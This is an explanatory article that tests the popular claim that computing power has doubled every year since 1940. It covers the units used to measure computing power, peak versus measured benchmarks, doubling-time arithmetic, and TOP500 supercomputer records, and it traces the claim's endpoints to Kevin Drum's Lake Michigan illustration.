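# Growth in computing power since 1940 and how well an annual doubling describes it

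## What is computing power, and how is its growth measured?

Computing power is the rate at which a machine carries out basic operations on numbers, usually given in calculations per second. A person with pencil and paper does a small fraction of one calculation per second, while the fastest scientific computer of late 2026 does about two quintillion (2 × 10^18). A popular summary holds that computing power has doubled every year since 1940, from about one calculation per second to roughly 3.6 × 10^16 in 2021. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as a calculation, and on whether the figures describe a single machine, a dollar's worth of hardware, or all the machines in use.

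A rate of computation also differs from an amount, though people use the word "compute" for both. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 essay on hardware for AI, compares the number of operations in a task to a distance. Finding the quickest route across a city might take ten million operations, and the time needed depends on the computer's speed, just as travel time depends on the vehicle's. Training compute is an amount, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, while calculations per second is a rate.

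### What counts as a calculation

The Harvard Mark II, a relay computer of the late 1940s, took an eighth of a second to add two ten-digit decimal numbers. A modern scientific computer works mostly on 64-bit floating-point numbers. A bit is a binary digit, and "floating-point" means that each number is stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A 64-bit floating-point number has a precision of about 16 decimal digits. An AI chip may multiply 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values, compared with 1,000 for a three-digit decimal number.

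Each of these operations counts as one calculation in the statistics, but they require very different amounts of work. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Multiplying two 8-bit integers this way takes 64 one-bit products, while multiplying the significant digits of two 64-bit floating-point numbers, 53 bits each, takes 2,809. Real circuits use shortcuts, but far more 8-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones still fit on the same piece of silicon.

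The choice of operation matters as well. The Harvard Mark I, the Mark II's predecessor, handled 23-digit numbers, and Tam, in *The Mechanical Monsters*, lists 0.3 seconds for an addition and up to 6 seconds for a multiplication. That is either three calculations per second or one every six seconds. The usual way out is to fix a mix of operations. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, an economist's attempt to put pencils, adding machines and microprocessors on one scale, describes a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec that weights additions to multiplications seven to one:

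power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time) / 8]

The denominator is the average time per operation. For the Mark I, this is (7 × 0.3 + 6) / 8, or about one second. The numerator increases with memory size and with the length of a "word", the block of digits that a machine handles at once.

Nordhaus uses yet another unit, in which the speed of manual calculation is one. This is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. With Moravec's mix, that person averages about 16 seconds per operation, so one "computation per second" on Nordhaus's scale is much less than one arithmetic operation per second.

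Two other units turn up constantly:

- **MIPS**, millions of instructions per second, is an older measure for general-purpose computers. An instruction is any single order to the processor, including orders to move or compare data. A processor's MIPS rating is its clock rate divided by the clock ticks that an instruction takes, divided by a million: a billion ticks per second at two ticks per instruction gives 500 MIPS.
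- **FLOP/s**, floating-point operations per second, is the usual unit for scientific computers and AI chips. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the organisation that has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993, restricts it to 64-bit additions and multiplications. Chip makers apply it to shorter numbers too. The prefixes run giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18).

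By convention, the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, is a one-MIPS machine. On Nordhaus's scale it scores about 150 million. The choice of unit doesn't affect measured growth as long as a series uses the same unit throughout, because a constant factor cancels when a later value is divided by an earlier one. But no test suits both an adding machine and a modern processor, so long series have to change units along the way, which can introduce errors. Nordhaus links addition times to instruction counts and then to modern test programs. He warns of large errors before 1945, where estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

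### Number format

Whether computing power appears to have grown at all can depend on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. The table compares two NVIDIA AI chips, the H100, announced in 2022, and Rubin, which was entering full production in 2026. The figures, in trillions of operations per second, come from NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 and its preliminary datasheet for Rubin.

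| Format | H100 | Rubin | Rubin relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating-point | 34 | 33 | about the same |
| 32-bit floating-point | 67 | 130 | 1.9 times |
| 16-bit floating-point | 990 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| 8-bit floating-point | 1,980 | 17,500 | 8.8 times |
| 4-bit floating-point | none listed | 35,000 | – |
| 8-bit integer | 1,980 | 250 | one eighth |

So one could report a ninefold rise, no change or a steep fall from the same two chips. (For multiplying 64-bit matrices, the H100 has special circuits that reach 67 trillion operations per second, and Rubin reaches 200 trillion by imitating 64-bit arithmetic with shorter numbers.) Comparing a 64-bit figure for the older chip with a 4-bit figure for the newer one gives a thousandfold improvement, nearly all of it from the change of format.

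NVIDIA's advertised rates for the H100 at 16 and 8 bits assume "sparse" data, in which half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. The table lists half of each advertised rate, which is the rate for ordinary, "dense" data.

### Peak and measured performance

All the chip figures above are peak performance, the most the hardware could do in theory. TOP500 calls this a "paper computation", and it is easy to reproduce. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list at the end of 2026 is LineShine in Shenzhen, which has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second. If each core completes 128 operations per tick, the product is 2.736 exaFLOP/s, which equals the published peak.

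Measured performance is the speed a machine achieves on a test program. For the TOP500 list that program is Linpack, which solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80 percent of its peak, according to TOP500 (2026). The list's rules forbid Strassen's algorithm, a way of multiplying matrices with fewer operations, because it would distort the measured rate of execution.

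Linpack is an easier test than HPCG, a second program that makes heavier demands on memory. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine's HPCG score as 22 petaFLOP/s, one percent of its Linpack result. Both tests use the same arithmetic circuits, but during HPCG the circuits are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. Scores vary even more for El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* lists 16.7 exaFLOP/s on a test that allows shorter number formats, 1.742 on Linpack and 0.017 on HPCG. The highest score is nearly a thousand times the lowest, a difference equal to a decade of progress at one doubling a year.

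### One machine, one dollar, or everything installed

Even with the unit settled, "computing power" can refer to three quantities, and each has grown at its own rate.

The speed of one machine determines how large a problem it can finish in a given time, such as a weather forecast due the next day. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and it determines what a fixed budget can do. Installed capacity is the combined calculations per second of all machines of a given kind in use, and it measures how much computing a country or an industry can do in total.

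Joining two identical computers can double the speed without improving price-performance, so the fastest machines can get faster simply because governments spend more on them. Price-performance can also improve faster than speed. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s, while the cost of a unit of computing power fell about twelvefold. The arrival of small, cheap personal computers probably held down the median speed.

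Installed capacity is the hardest of the three to measure, since nobody keeps a register of every computer. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the November 2026 TOP500 list, gives the combined Linpack performance of all 500 machines as 19.57 exaFLOP/s. LineShine alone supplies about 11 percent of that. But most new hardware now goes into AI data centres that never appear on the list. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI chips together equal more than 15 million H100s. At the H100's dense 16-bit rate, that would be about 15,000 exaFLOP/s. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the TOP500 figure is measured 64-bit performance and the AI chip figure is peak 16-bit performance.

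### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time, T, is then constant too, and a quantity that starts at P0 reaches P0 × 2^(t/T) after a time t. If one knows the values P1 and P2 at two dates that lie Δt apart, the doubling time is

T = Δt / log2(P2 / P1)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two values is the number of doublings between them. Nordhaus finds that computing power rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion between manual calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. That is 40.9 doublings in 156 years, or an average of one every 3.8 years.

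If one knows the growth rate g per period instead, the formula is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The combined performance of the TOP500 machines grew by 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026. With g = 0.044, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0431, or 16.1 half-years. Performance would take about eight years to double if that pace lasted, but a single half-year is weak evidence that it will.

Some authors, including Nordhaus, report logarithmic growth rates, for which the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate. Logarithmic rates nearly match ordinary percentage rates when growth is slow, but not at the speeds common in computing. Doubling every year is 100 percent annual growth as an ordinary rate and 69.3 percent as a logarithmic rate.

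Small differences in doubling time compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | about 1,000-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 2½ years | 32% | 16-fold |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. That interval has been given as both one year and two years, and the growth predicted over a decade differs between them by a factor of 32.

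### Reading a logarithmic chart

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that doubles every year looks almost flat until the final few years, because each year's rise equals the previous year's value. Charts of computing power therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10^15 to 10^16. The base-2 logarithm of P0 × 2^(t/T) is log2(P0) + t/T, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means that the doubling time is shrinking.

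A logarithmic chart makes large differences look small. On a chart that is 16 centimetres tall and covers 16 orders of magnitude, each factor of ten takes up one centimetre. A decade of doubling every 18 months lifts the line by 2 centimetres, and a decade of doubling every two and a half years lifts it by 1.2. The 8-millimetre gap represents a sixfold difference in performance, but readers can easily mistake it for scatter among the machines. Nordhaus's chart of computing speed looks fairly straight from the Second World War onwards, but the logarithmic growth rate of the median machine fell from 47 percent a year between the 1940s and 1950s to 8 percent between the 1970s and 1980s, then rose to 54 percent in the decade after. These rates correspond to doubling times of a year and a half, almost nine years, and a year and a quarter. A single average can hide a lasting change in the growth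 rate as well as a temporary dip. For the training compute of 57 AI systems from 1957 to 2021, *Transformative AI and Compute* finds an overall doubling time of 11.5 months, close to the popular figure of one year, but 18 months for the systems before 2012 and 6.2 months for those after.

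## Where do the 1940 and 2021 figures come from, and do they show a doubling every year?

The figures in the popular summary do not show a doubling every year. Growth from 1 in 1940 to 3.6 × 10^16 in 2021 is log2(3.6 × 10^16), or 55.0, doublings in 81 years. That is one doubling every 17.7 months, or growth of 60 percent a year. Doubling every year would have produced 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24, by 2021, which is 67 million times the summary's figure.

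The gap is too wide to be explained by different definitions of a calculation. Doubling every year from 1 calculation per second in 1940 gives 2.4 × 10^24 in 2021, which is 160 times Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI chips in late 2026 (about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second at 16 bits). Working backwards from 3.6 × 10^16 in 2021 at the same rate doesn't work either, because the 1940 machine would have needed more than two years for a single calculation. An annual doubling from 1 in 1940 would also have reached 3.6 × 10^16 by 1995, when the world's fastest computer was about 200,000 times slower.

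The 1940 and 2021 figures together determine the average growth rate. Both are defensible as rough figures for real machines, so the annual doubling must be wrong.

### A suspicious power of two

The number 2^55 is 36,028,797,018,963,968, which rounds to 3.6 × 10^16. A real computer's speed would match that figure only by chance. Any speed between 3.55 and 3.65 × 10^16 rounds to it, and that range covers about 4 percent of a doubling, so a measured speed would match roughly one time in 25. This is far from proof, but the simplest explanation is that somebody calculated the figure by starting with 1 and doubling it 55 times.

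### Lake Michigan

The best candidate for that person is a reader of Kevin Drum, an American journalist who published a thought experiment in the magazine Mother Jones in 2013. The forum post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* quotes the passage. It is 1940 and Lake Michigan is empty. Someone pours in one fluid ounce of water and then, every 18 months, twice as much as the time before. By 1970 the lake holds 16,000 gallons, about as much as a swimming pool. It has a few inches of water here and there in 2010 and about 40 feet in 2020, and it is full by 2025.

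Drum's doubling time is therefore 18 months, and 81 years happens to be exactly 54 periods of 18 months. By 2021 the person at the lake has poured 55 times, counting the first ounce, and the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^54 = 2^55 − 1 ≈ 3.6 × 10^16 fluid ounces

This is the popular figure for 2021. The last pour alone is only half as much, 2^54 or 1.8 × 10^16 ounces, so the match depends on Drum counting all the water in the lake. He does. After the pour of 1970 the total is 16,384 gallons, as in his text, while that pour by itself is 8,192. (His figure for 1960, "a bit more than 150 gallons", is looser, since strict 18-month steps give 128.)

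If the figure does come from the lake, someone mistook a running total for a speed. A computer that did one calculation per second in 1940 and doubled its speed every 18 months would have reached 1.8 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2021. Using the total instead adds one doubling, which would also explain why the endpoints give a doubling time of 17.7 months rather than 18.

It was easy to turn ounces into calculations because Drum's readers were already doing it. ConservativeHome, a British political site, explained that Drum started in 1940 because the first programmable computer was invented then, and that he chose Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces equals the human brain's calculations per second. It concluded that for every calculation per second in 1940, computers would manage 10^16 by 2025. After interviewing Drum, Wood (2013) equated the same two figures in *Your Brain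 = Lake Michigan*, put the brain at 10 petaFLOP/s, and reported that Drum expected an average computer to match it by 2025. Matching it would take ten of the H100 chips described above, even at 16 bits.

Lake Michigan's volume only loosely matches the brain estimate. The lake holds about 4,900 cubic kilometres, or 1.7 × 10^17 US fluid ounces, some 17 times the figure for the brain. Drum's schedule fills the real lake in 2025, but it passes the brain figure of 10^16 in about 2018. The popular figure for 2021 therefore fits the lake's volume but not the brain estimate it was meant to represent.

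Drum offered all of this as an illustration, not a measurement. In a blog post introducing the article, Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), he said the lake was his way of explaining the "back half of the chessboard", an analogy he credits to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In the old puzzle behind it, one grain of rice goes on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and nearly all the rice ends up on the last few squares. Drum also said he meant the article mainly as a provocation.

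In a second article on the same theme, in Mother Jones (2017), he also changed the doubling time to "every couple of years" and wrote that human-level AI would arrive around 2045. One calculation per second in 1940, doubled every two years, reaches 10 petaFLOP/s in 2046, so he probably made his new chart with the same kind of sum and a longer interval. That interval gives 1.6 × 10^12 calculations per second for 2021, about 23,000 times less than the popular figure.

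The original version of the lake comparison has been the more memorable one. Gizmodo's *When Will Computers Be as Powerful as the Human Brain?* shared the magazine's animation of it and remarked that everyone knows computing power doubles roughly every 18 months. Kotak, writing on a forum after the end of 2025, recalled the animation, said the lake was now full and continued the doubling from there. The 18-month rule has some support for the middle of the period, since Our World in Data gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the capacity of computers from 1975 to 2009. Drum's calculation also applies the rule to the 35 years before 1975.

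### Other possible origins

Kurzweil's work could be a second source. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he discussed a computing chart covering 1939 to 2021, nearly the same dates as the popular claim. But the chart plots price-performance. A machine that did one calculation per second and cost more than a dollar scores below 1 on that scale, so the starting value of 1 cannot come from the chart. Someone might have taken only the size of the gain from Kurzweil. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he put the gain per dollar since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about twice the popular ratio and equivalent to a doubling roughly every 18 months.

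Kurzweil also made a forecast close to the 2021 figure. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, listed among his predictions that by 2020, $1,000 would buy a computer that does 10^16 calculations per second. Reaching 3.6 × 10^16 in 2021 would take nearly two doublings in one year, so this forecast fits less well than the lake example.

The origin of the figures remains unproven. Drum's passage about the lake accounts for the starting date, the starting value and both digits of the final figure, so a coincidence seems unlikely. But the passage has no entry for 2021, and no known publication derives the two endpoints from it. The passage also doesn't explain "every year". That phrase may come from the original 1965 version of Moore's law, which described a doubling every year, but this is a guess.

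### Real machines around 1940

The endpoints may be about right even if somebody calculated them. One calculation per second is a good description of the speed of the machines that the German engineer Konrad Zuse was building in Berlin. *The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers* (2016) dates the first of them, the mechanical Z1, to between 1935/36 and 1937/38, and describes it as a programmable machine that already used binary floating-point numbers. It performed about one operation per second when it worked. According to *The Z1* (2014), neither the original nor the replica that Zuse built in the 1980s was ever reliable enough to run unattended for long.

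Zuse's Z2 of 1940, which used telephone relays for arithmetic, took 0.8 seconds to add two 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 additions per second. The Z3, finished in 1941, added floating-point numbers at the same speed and took about three seconds to multiply. With Moravec's mix of seven additions to one multiplication, the Z3 averages (7 × 0.8 + 3) / 8, or just under 1.1 seconds per operation.

Other machines of those years were slower or faster. The relay calculator that George Stibitz designed at Bell Labs, in service from January 1940, took around 30 seconds to divide one complex number by another. Complex numbers have two parts, and the schoolbook method for dividing them needs eleven ordinary operations, so the machine did about one every three seconds. By 1942, John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had built an electronic machine at Iowa State College with 30 adding circuits that worked in parallel,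 once a second, for a total of 30 additions per second. But the Atanasoff-Berry Computer could only solve sets of linear equations, and its storage for intermediate results never worked reliably.

A fair range for 1940 to 1942 is from a third of a calculation per second to 30, depending on whether a special-purpose machine counts. The date is also approximate. It would be 1938 based on the Z1 or 1941 based on the Z3, and 1940 is mainly a round number between them.

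### Real machines in 2021

The candidates for 2021 are much further apart. NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI chip of that year, had a peak of 312 trillion operations per second (3.12 × 10^14) on 16-bit numbers, so about 115 of them would be needed to reach the popular figure of 3.6 × 10^16. HPC5, a supercomputer that the energy company Eni ran in Italy, almost matched that figure, with a measured 35.5 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, and ranked ninth in the world. Fugaku in Japan held the record at 442 petaFLOP/s (4.4 × 10^17), twelve times the popular figure. The fastest computer of 2013 had already come close to 3.6 × 10^16, so as a record that figure was years out of date by 2021.

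"Computing power in 2021" can mean one chip (the A100), a large corporate supercomputer (HPC5) or the fastest machine on Earth (Fugaku), which is 1,400 times as fast as the chip. Starting from one calculation per second in 1940, the doubling time is 20.2 months for the A100, 17.7 for HPC5 and 16.6 for Fugaku. Doubling every year would have led to a speed more than five million times Fugaku's. Fugaku also scored about 2 exaFLOP/s on a test that allows shorter number formats, but using that score only reduces the doubling time to 16.0 months.

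### What happens if the endpoints are wrong

The doubling time changes so little because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the endpoints. Changing either endpoint tenfold adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which is 6 percent of 55.

| Value in 1940 | Value in 2021 | Doublings | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 55.0 | 17.7 months | 60% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 58.3 | 16.7 months | 65% |
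| 10 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 51.7 | 18.8 months | 56% |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 58.3 | 16.7 months | 65% |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 51.7 | 18.8 months | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 61.6 | 15.8 months | 69% |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 48.4 | 20.1 months | 51% |

Changing the starting date matters even less. The same 55 doublings take 18.1 months each if the count begins in 1938, and 17.5 if it begins in 1941. For the doubling time to be one year, the endpoints would have to understate total growth by nearly eight orders of magnitude.

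Almost any sensible pair of machines gives a doubling time between 16 and 20 months. An annual doubling can therefore be safely rejected, but comparing two endpoints is a weak test of finer claims, so a result near 18 months is poor evidence for an 18-month law.

### The path between the endpoints

An endpoint estimate also contains no information about the years in between. The average logarithmic growth rate over 81 years is the sum of the 81 yearly steps divided by 81:

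[(ln P1941 − ln P1940) + (ln P1942 − ln P1941) + … + (ln P2021 − ln P2020)] / 81

The 17.7-month doubling time depends only on the first and last values, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. Steady growth, a single jump followed by decades of stagnation, and a slow start with a fast finish would all give the same figure if they began and ended at the same values.

Estimates of computing per dollar show slower growth at first and faster growth later. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, found that the computing available for $1,000 rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, or one doubling every two years, and then grew faster. If the speed of machines had followed the same course until 1980, it would have doubled 20 times by then, and could still have completed the 55 doublings by 2021 by doubling every 14 months from 1980 onwards.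 Steady growth would give the same 1940 and 2021 figures, so those two figures alone can't show which happened.

In *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the study described above, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that performance grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. This is close to the 60 percent calculated from the endpoints but does not clearly confirm it, because his figure accounts for cost and, as the research group AI Impacts points out, averages over decades with markedly different rates.

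The speed of single machines soon rose far above a steady doubling. ENIAC, the American electronic computer first shown to the public in February 1946, could make 5,000 additions per second, according to National Geographic's *How supercomputers paved the way for laptops and chatbots*. That was more than a thousand times as many as the Harvard Mark I of two years before. Starting at 1 calculation per second in 1940 and doubling every 17.7 months gives only 17 per second in 1946, and does not reach 5,000 until 1958.

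## How fast have the fastest computers improved?

The jump from the Harvard Mark I to ENIAC was the largest increase ever in the speed of the fastest operating computer. That speed then doubled about every two years until the early 1990s and about once a year from 1993 to 2013. Since 2013 it has doubled only about every 27 months, so an annual doubling describes just two of the eight decades well.

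### Record machines since 1944

| Date | Machine | Calculations per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Harvard Mark I | 3 | additions, 23 decimal digits |
| 1946 | ENIAC | 5,000 | additions, 10 decimal digits |
| 1951 | Whirlwind | 20,000 | instructions, 16-bit |
| 1961 | IBM Stretch | 1.2 million | instructions, 64-bit |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 3 million | peak floating-point, 60-bit |
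| 1976 | Cray-1 | 160 million | peak floating-point, 64-bit |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | 1.9 billion | peak floating-point, 64-bit |
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 billion | Linpack, 64-bit |
| Nov 1998 | ASCI Red | 1.34 × 10^12 | Linpack, 64-bit |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | Linpack, 64-bit |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 3.39 × 10^16 | Linpack, 64-bit |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | 4.16 × 10^17 | Linpack, 64-bit |
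| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.10 × 10^18 | Linpack, 64-bit |
| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | 1.74 × 10^18 | Linpack, 64-bit |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 × 10^18 | Linpack, 64-bit |

Other machines held the record between some of these dates, and several owners later raised their machines' scores. El Capitan's score, for instance, is now 1.81 × 10^18.

The unit changes from additions to instructions, then to peak floating-point speed, and finally to measured speed. The last change is the easiest to correct for, because TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists both a peak of 131 billion floating-point operations per second and a measured 59.7 billion for the same machine. Comparing the Cray-1's peak with the CM-5's measured speed would understate growth by a little over one doubling.

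The early improvements are harder to measure. ENIAC could do 5,000 additions per second, but multiplication took 2.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for addition, so with Moravec's mix of operations it did about 1,900 per second. ENIAC was more than a thousand times as fast as the Mark I by either measure, but the doubling time from ENIAC to the CDC 6600 is 23 months with the higher figure and 20 with the lower one.

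These speeds also don't include the time it took to set a machine up. ENIAC's operators programmed it with cables and switches, which could take days. EDSAC, a British computer of 1949, was much easier to use because it kept its program in memory along with the data, but it carried out only about 650 instructions per second. By 1951, MIT's Whirlwind had a stored program and was faster than ENIAC.

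The doubling time was 25 months from the CDC 6600 to the Cray-1 and 21 months from the Cray-1 to the CM-5, using peak speeds for the second comparison. Progress in the era of the classic supercomputers was therefore slower than the endpoints of the popular summary imply.

Any long average depends heavily on whether it includes the jump to ENIAC. The record doubled 59 times in the 82 years from the Mark I to LineShine, or once every 16.6 months, but nearly 11 of those doublings came in the first two years. Starting with ENIAC instead gives a doubling time of 19.7 months.

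### How TOP500 measures speed

The record is much more consistent from 1993 onwards, because every speed is a Linpack result. Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier (1993) drew up the first list, in *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites*, to improve statistics about supercomputers. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the list was meant to replace any fixed definition of a supercomputer with one that adapts as machines improve. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) says that the project began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany and that its founders updated the list in November 1993 out of curiosity.

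Solving n linear equations with n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ + 2n² additions and multiplications, and the Linpack score is that count divided by the running time. The CM-5 solved 52,224 equations in its record run, which requires 9.5 × 10^13 operations, or about 27 minutes at 59.7 billion operations per second.

The owner may choose n, the number of equations, and a larger n usually gives a better score. With 24,064 equations, the CM-5 reached only half its record speed. The number of calculations grows with the cube of n but the amount of data only with its square, so a larger problem involves more calculations for each number fetched, and the processors spend less time waiting for data.

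The record on HPCG, a more memory-intensive test than Linpack, has grown much more slowly in recent years. Fugaku scored 16 petaFLOP/s in November 2020, and LineShine leads with 22. At that pace the HPCG record would take about twelve years to double, while the Linpack record doubled about every two and a half years over the same period.

### Doubling times since 1993

The CM-5 led the first list, in June 1993. Roadrunner, which R&D World credits as the first supercomputer to reach a petaFLOP/s, led in June 2008 with 17,200 times the speed. That is 14.1 doublings in 15 years, or one every 12.8 months. The same sum for other periods, and for the list as a whole, gives these doubling times in months:

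| Period | Fastest machine | All 500 combined | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| June 2008 to June 2013 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| June 2013 to June 2026 | 25.9 | 24.4 | 32.6 |

(The combined totals at the four dates were 1.13 teraFLOP/s, 11.7 petaFLOP/s, 223 petaFLOP/s and 18.74 exaFLOP/s. The 500th machine reached 0.42 gigaFLOP/s, 9.0 teraFLOP/s, 96.6 teraFLOP/s and 2.66 petaFLOP/s.)

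An annual doubling nearly describes how the speed of the fastest computer grew from 1993 to 2013. The record rose 567,000-fold over those 20 years, about one doubling short of the 1,049,000-fold rise that strict annual doubling would have produced.

The choice of dates affects the doubling times slightly, because records come in jumps. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel overtook the CM-5 in November 1993 with 124 gigaFLOP/s, and starting there would lengthen the first period's doubling time from 12.8 to 13.4 months. The slowdown after 2013 appears with any reasonable choice of dates. If the record had doubled every year from Tianhe-2 on, the fastest machine of June 2026 would have been 126 times as fast as LineShine.

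Progress at the top has been especially slow lately. LineShine is almost exactly twice as fast as Frontier was four years earlier. The ten leading machines did not change between June and November 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). This lack of change brings the average doubling time since June 2013 to 26.7 months.

Growth at the bottom of the list slowed earlier and by more. When TOP500 (2020) remarked on a "flattening performance growth curve", a machine needed 1.32 petaFLOP/s to get onto the list. By June 2026 it needed 2.66, one doubling in five and a half years. The list's combined performance grew faster, largely because of a few enormous machines. The five machines of at least one exaFLOP/s supplied 39 percent of the total.

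### Bigger machines and bigger budgets

Record speeds depend on budgets as well as engineering, and chip counts help separate the two. The CM-5 had 1,024 processors, while LineShine has 45,360 processor chips with 304 cores each. LineShine is 37 million times as fast, which is 25.1 doublings, and 5.5 of these come from the larger number of chips. With a constant number of chips, the doubling time since 1993 would have been 20 months rather than 16. Chip counts are only a rough measure of spending, since a modern processor costs much more to develop than one from 1993.

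ASCI Red relied even more on having many processors. Parallel.ru's *Top500*, a copy of the November 1998 list, shows it with 9,152. That was nine times as many as the CM-5 had, and each was only two and a half times as fast.

Prices have risen too. The Cray-1 sold for about $8 million (roughly $45 million in today's money), and El Capitan cost about $600 million. Spending on that scale doesn't guarantee first place. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that the chip maker AMD is developing two machines in a $1 billion deal with the US Department of Energy, and that the first of them, Lux, entered the November 2026 list at number 14.

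LineShine's record is due in large part to its size. It is 22 percent faster than El Capitan but uses 42 percent more electricity, 42.2 megawatts against 29.7. It does 52 billion calculations per second for each watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan and 55 billion for Frontier, a machine from 2022. Unlike those two American machines, it does not use graphics-style accelerator chips.

### Why growth slowed after 2013

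Electricity seems to explain most of the slowdown at the top. A machine's speed is its power consumption multiplied by the calculations per second it gets from each watt, so one can split each period's growth in two:

| | Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 (2008–2013) | Tianhe-2 to LineShine (2013–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Power consumption | 2.3 to 17.8 megawatts | 17.8 to 42.2 megawatts |
| Doublings from more power | 2.9 | 1.2 |
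| Doublings from better efficiency | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Doubling time of efficiency | 28 months | 33 months |

Efficiency improved only a little more slowly in the second period, but power consumption, which had been doubling in under two years, took ten years to double. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, the record machine of 2026 would need about 3.5 gigawatts, the output of roughly three large nuclear reactors. Roadrunner was unusually efficient for 2008, which exaggerates power's contribution before 2013, but the contrast between the periods is too large for that to explain all of it.

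Analysts of the list noticed the slowdown early. The trade publication The Next Platform (2015) found that growth from one list to the next was at an all-time low, with few new machines at the top and far fewer replacements than usual lower down. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it mainly to slower progress in chips. The power each transistor used had stopped falling in proportion to its size, so engineers could no longer pack in more transistors and run them faster without producing more heat. Consistent with that date, the doubling time for the 500th machine lengthened after 2008. The fastest machines kept up the old pace for another five years, apparently by using much more electricity.

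The same article suggests that some buyers were saving their budgets for exascale machines, which reach 10^18 calculations per second. If this had been the main cause of the slowdown, growth should have rebounded once those machines arrived, but it barely did. The list's combined speed doubled every 26 months from June 2013 to November 2020, and every 24 months in the six years after that.

Slower replacement is easier to demonstrate. In June 2001, 132 machines from the previous list dropped off, a rate that would replace the whole list in about two years. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports 45 new machines on the November 2025 list. A year later there were just 27, the fewest ever. Replacing all 500 at that rate would take more than nine years.

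Keeping machines longer slows the list's growth only while replacement intervals are lengthening. If every owner replaced a computer after six years instead of two, the list would fall further behind the best technology, but once the lag stopped growing, the list would improve as fast as the technology did. Replacement intervals have lengthened for more than two decades, so this has persistently slowed growth in the lower ranks. It explains little about the record for the fastest computer, which depends on a single new machine. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that 9 of the top 25 machines were new, compared with only 8 percent of the remaining 475.

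The most recent explanation is that AI has drawn buyers away. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record-low turnover to AI data centres taking up new hardware. The list's organisers have also noted a shift towards AI "factories", according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Competition for chips may explain the recent shortage of new entries, but it can't have started the slowdown, which was visible years before AI companies were buying chips on anything like this scale.

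### Machines missing from the list

TOP500 ranks only computers for which it has a Linpack result, and some owners of very fast machines don't submit one. Secrecy has long been a problem for such records. Colossus, a British code-breaking machine, read 5,000 characters per second in 1944, but the government kept its existence secret until the 1970s.

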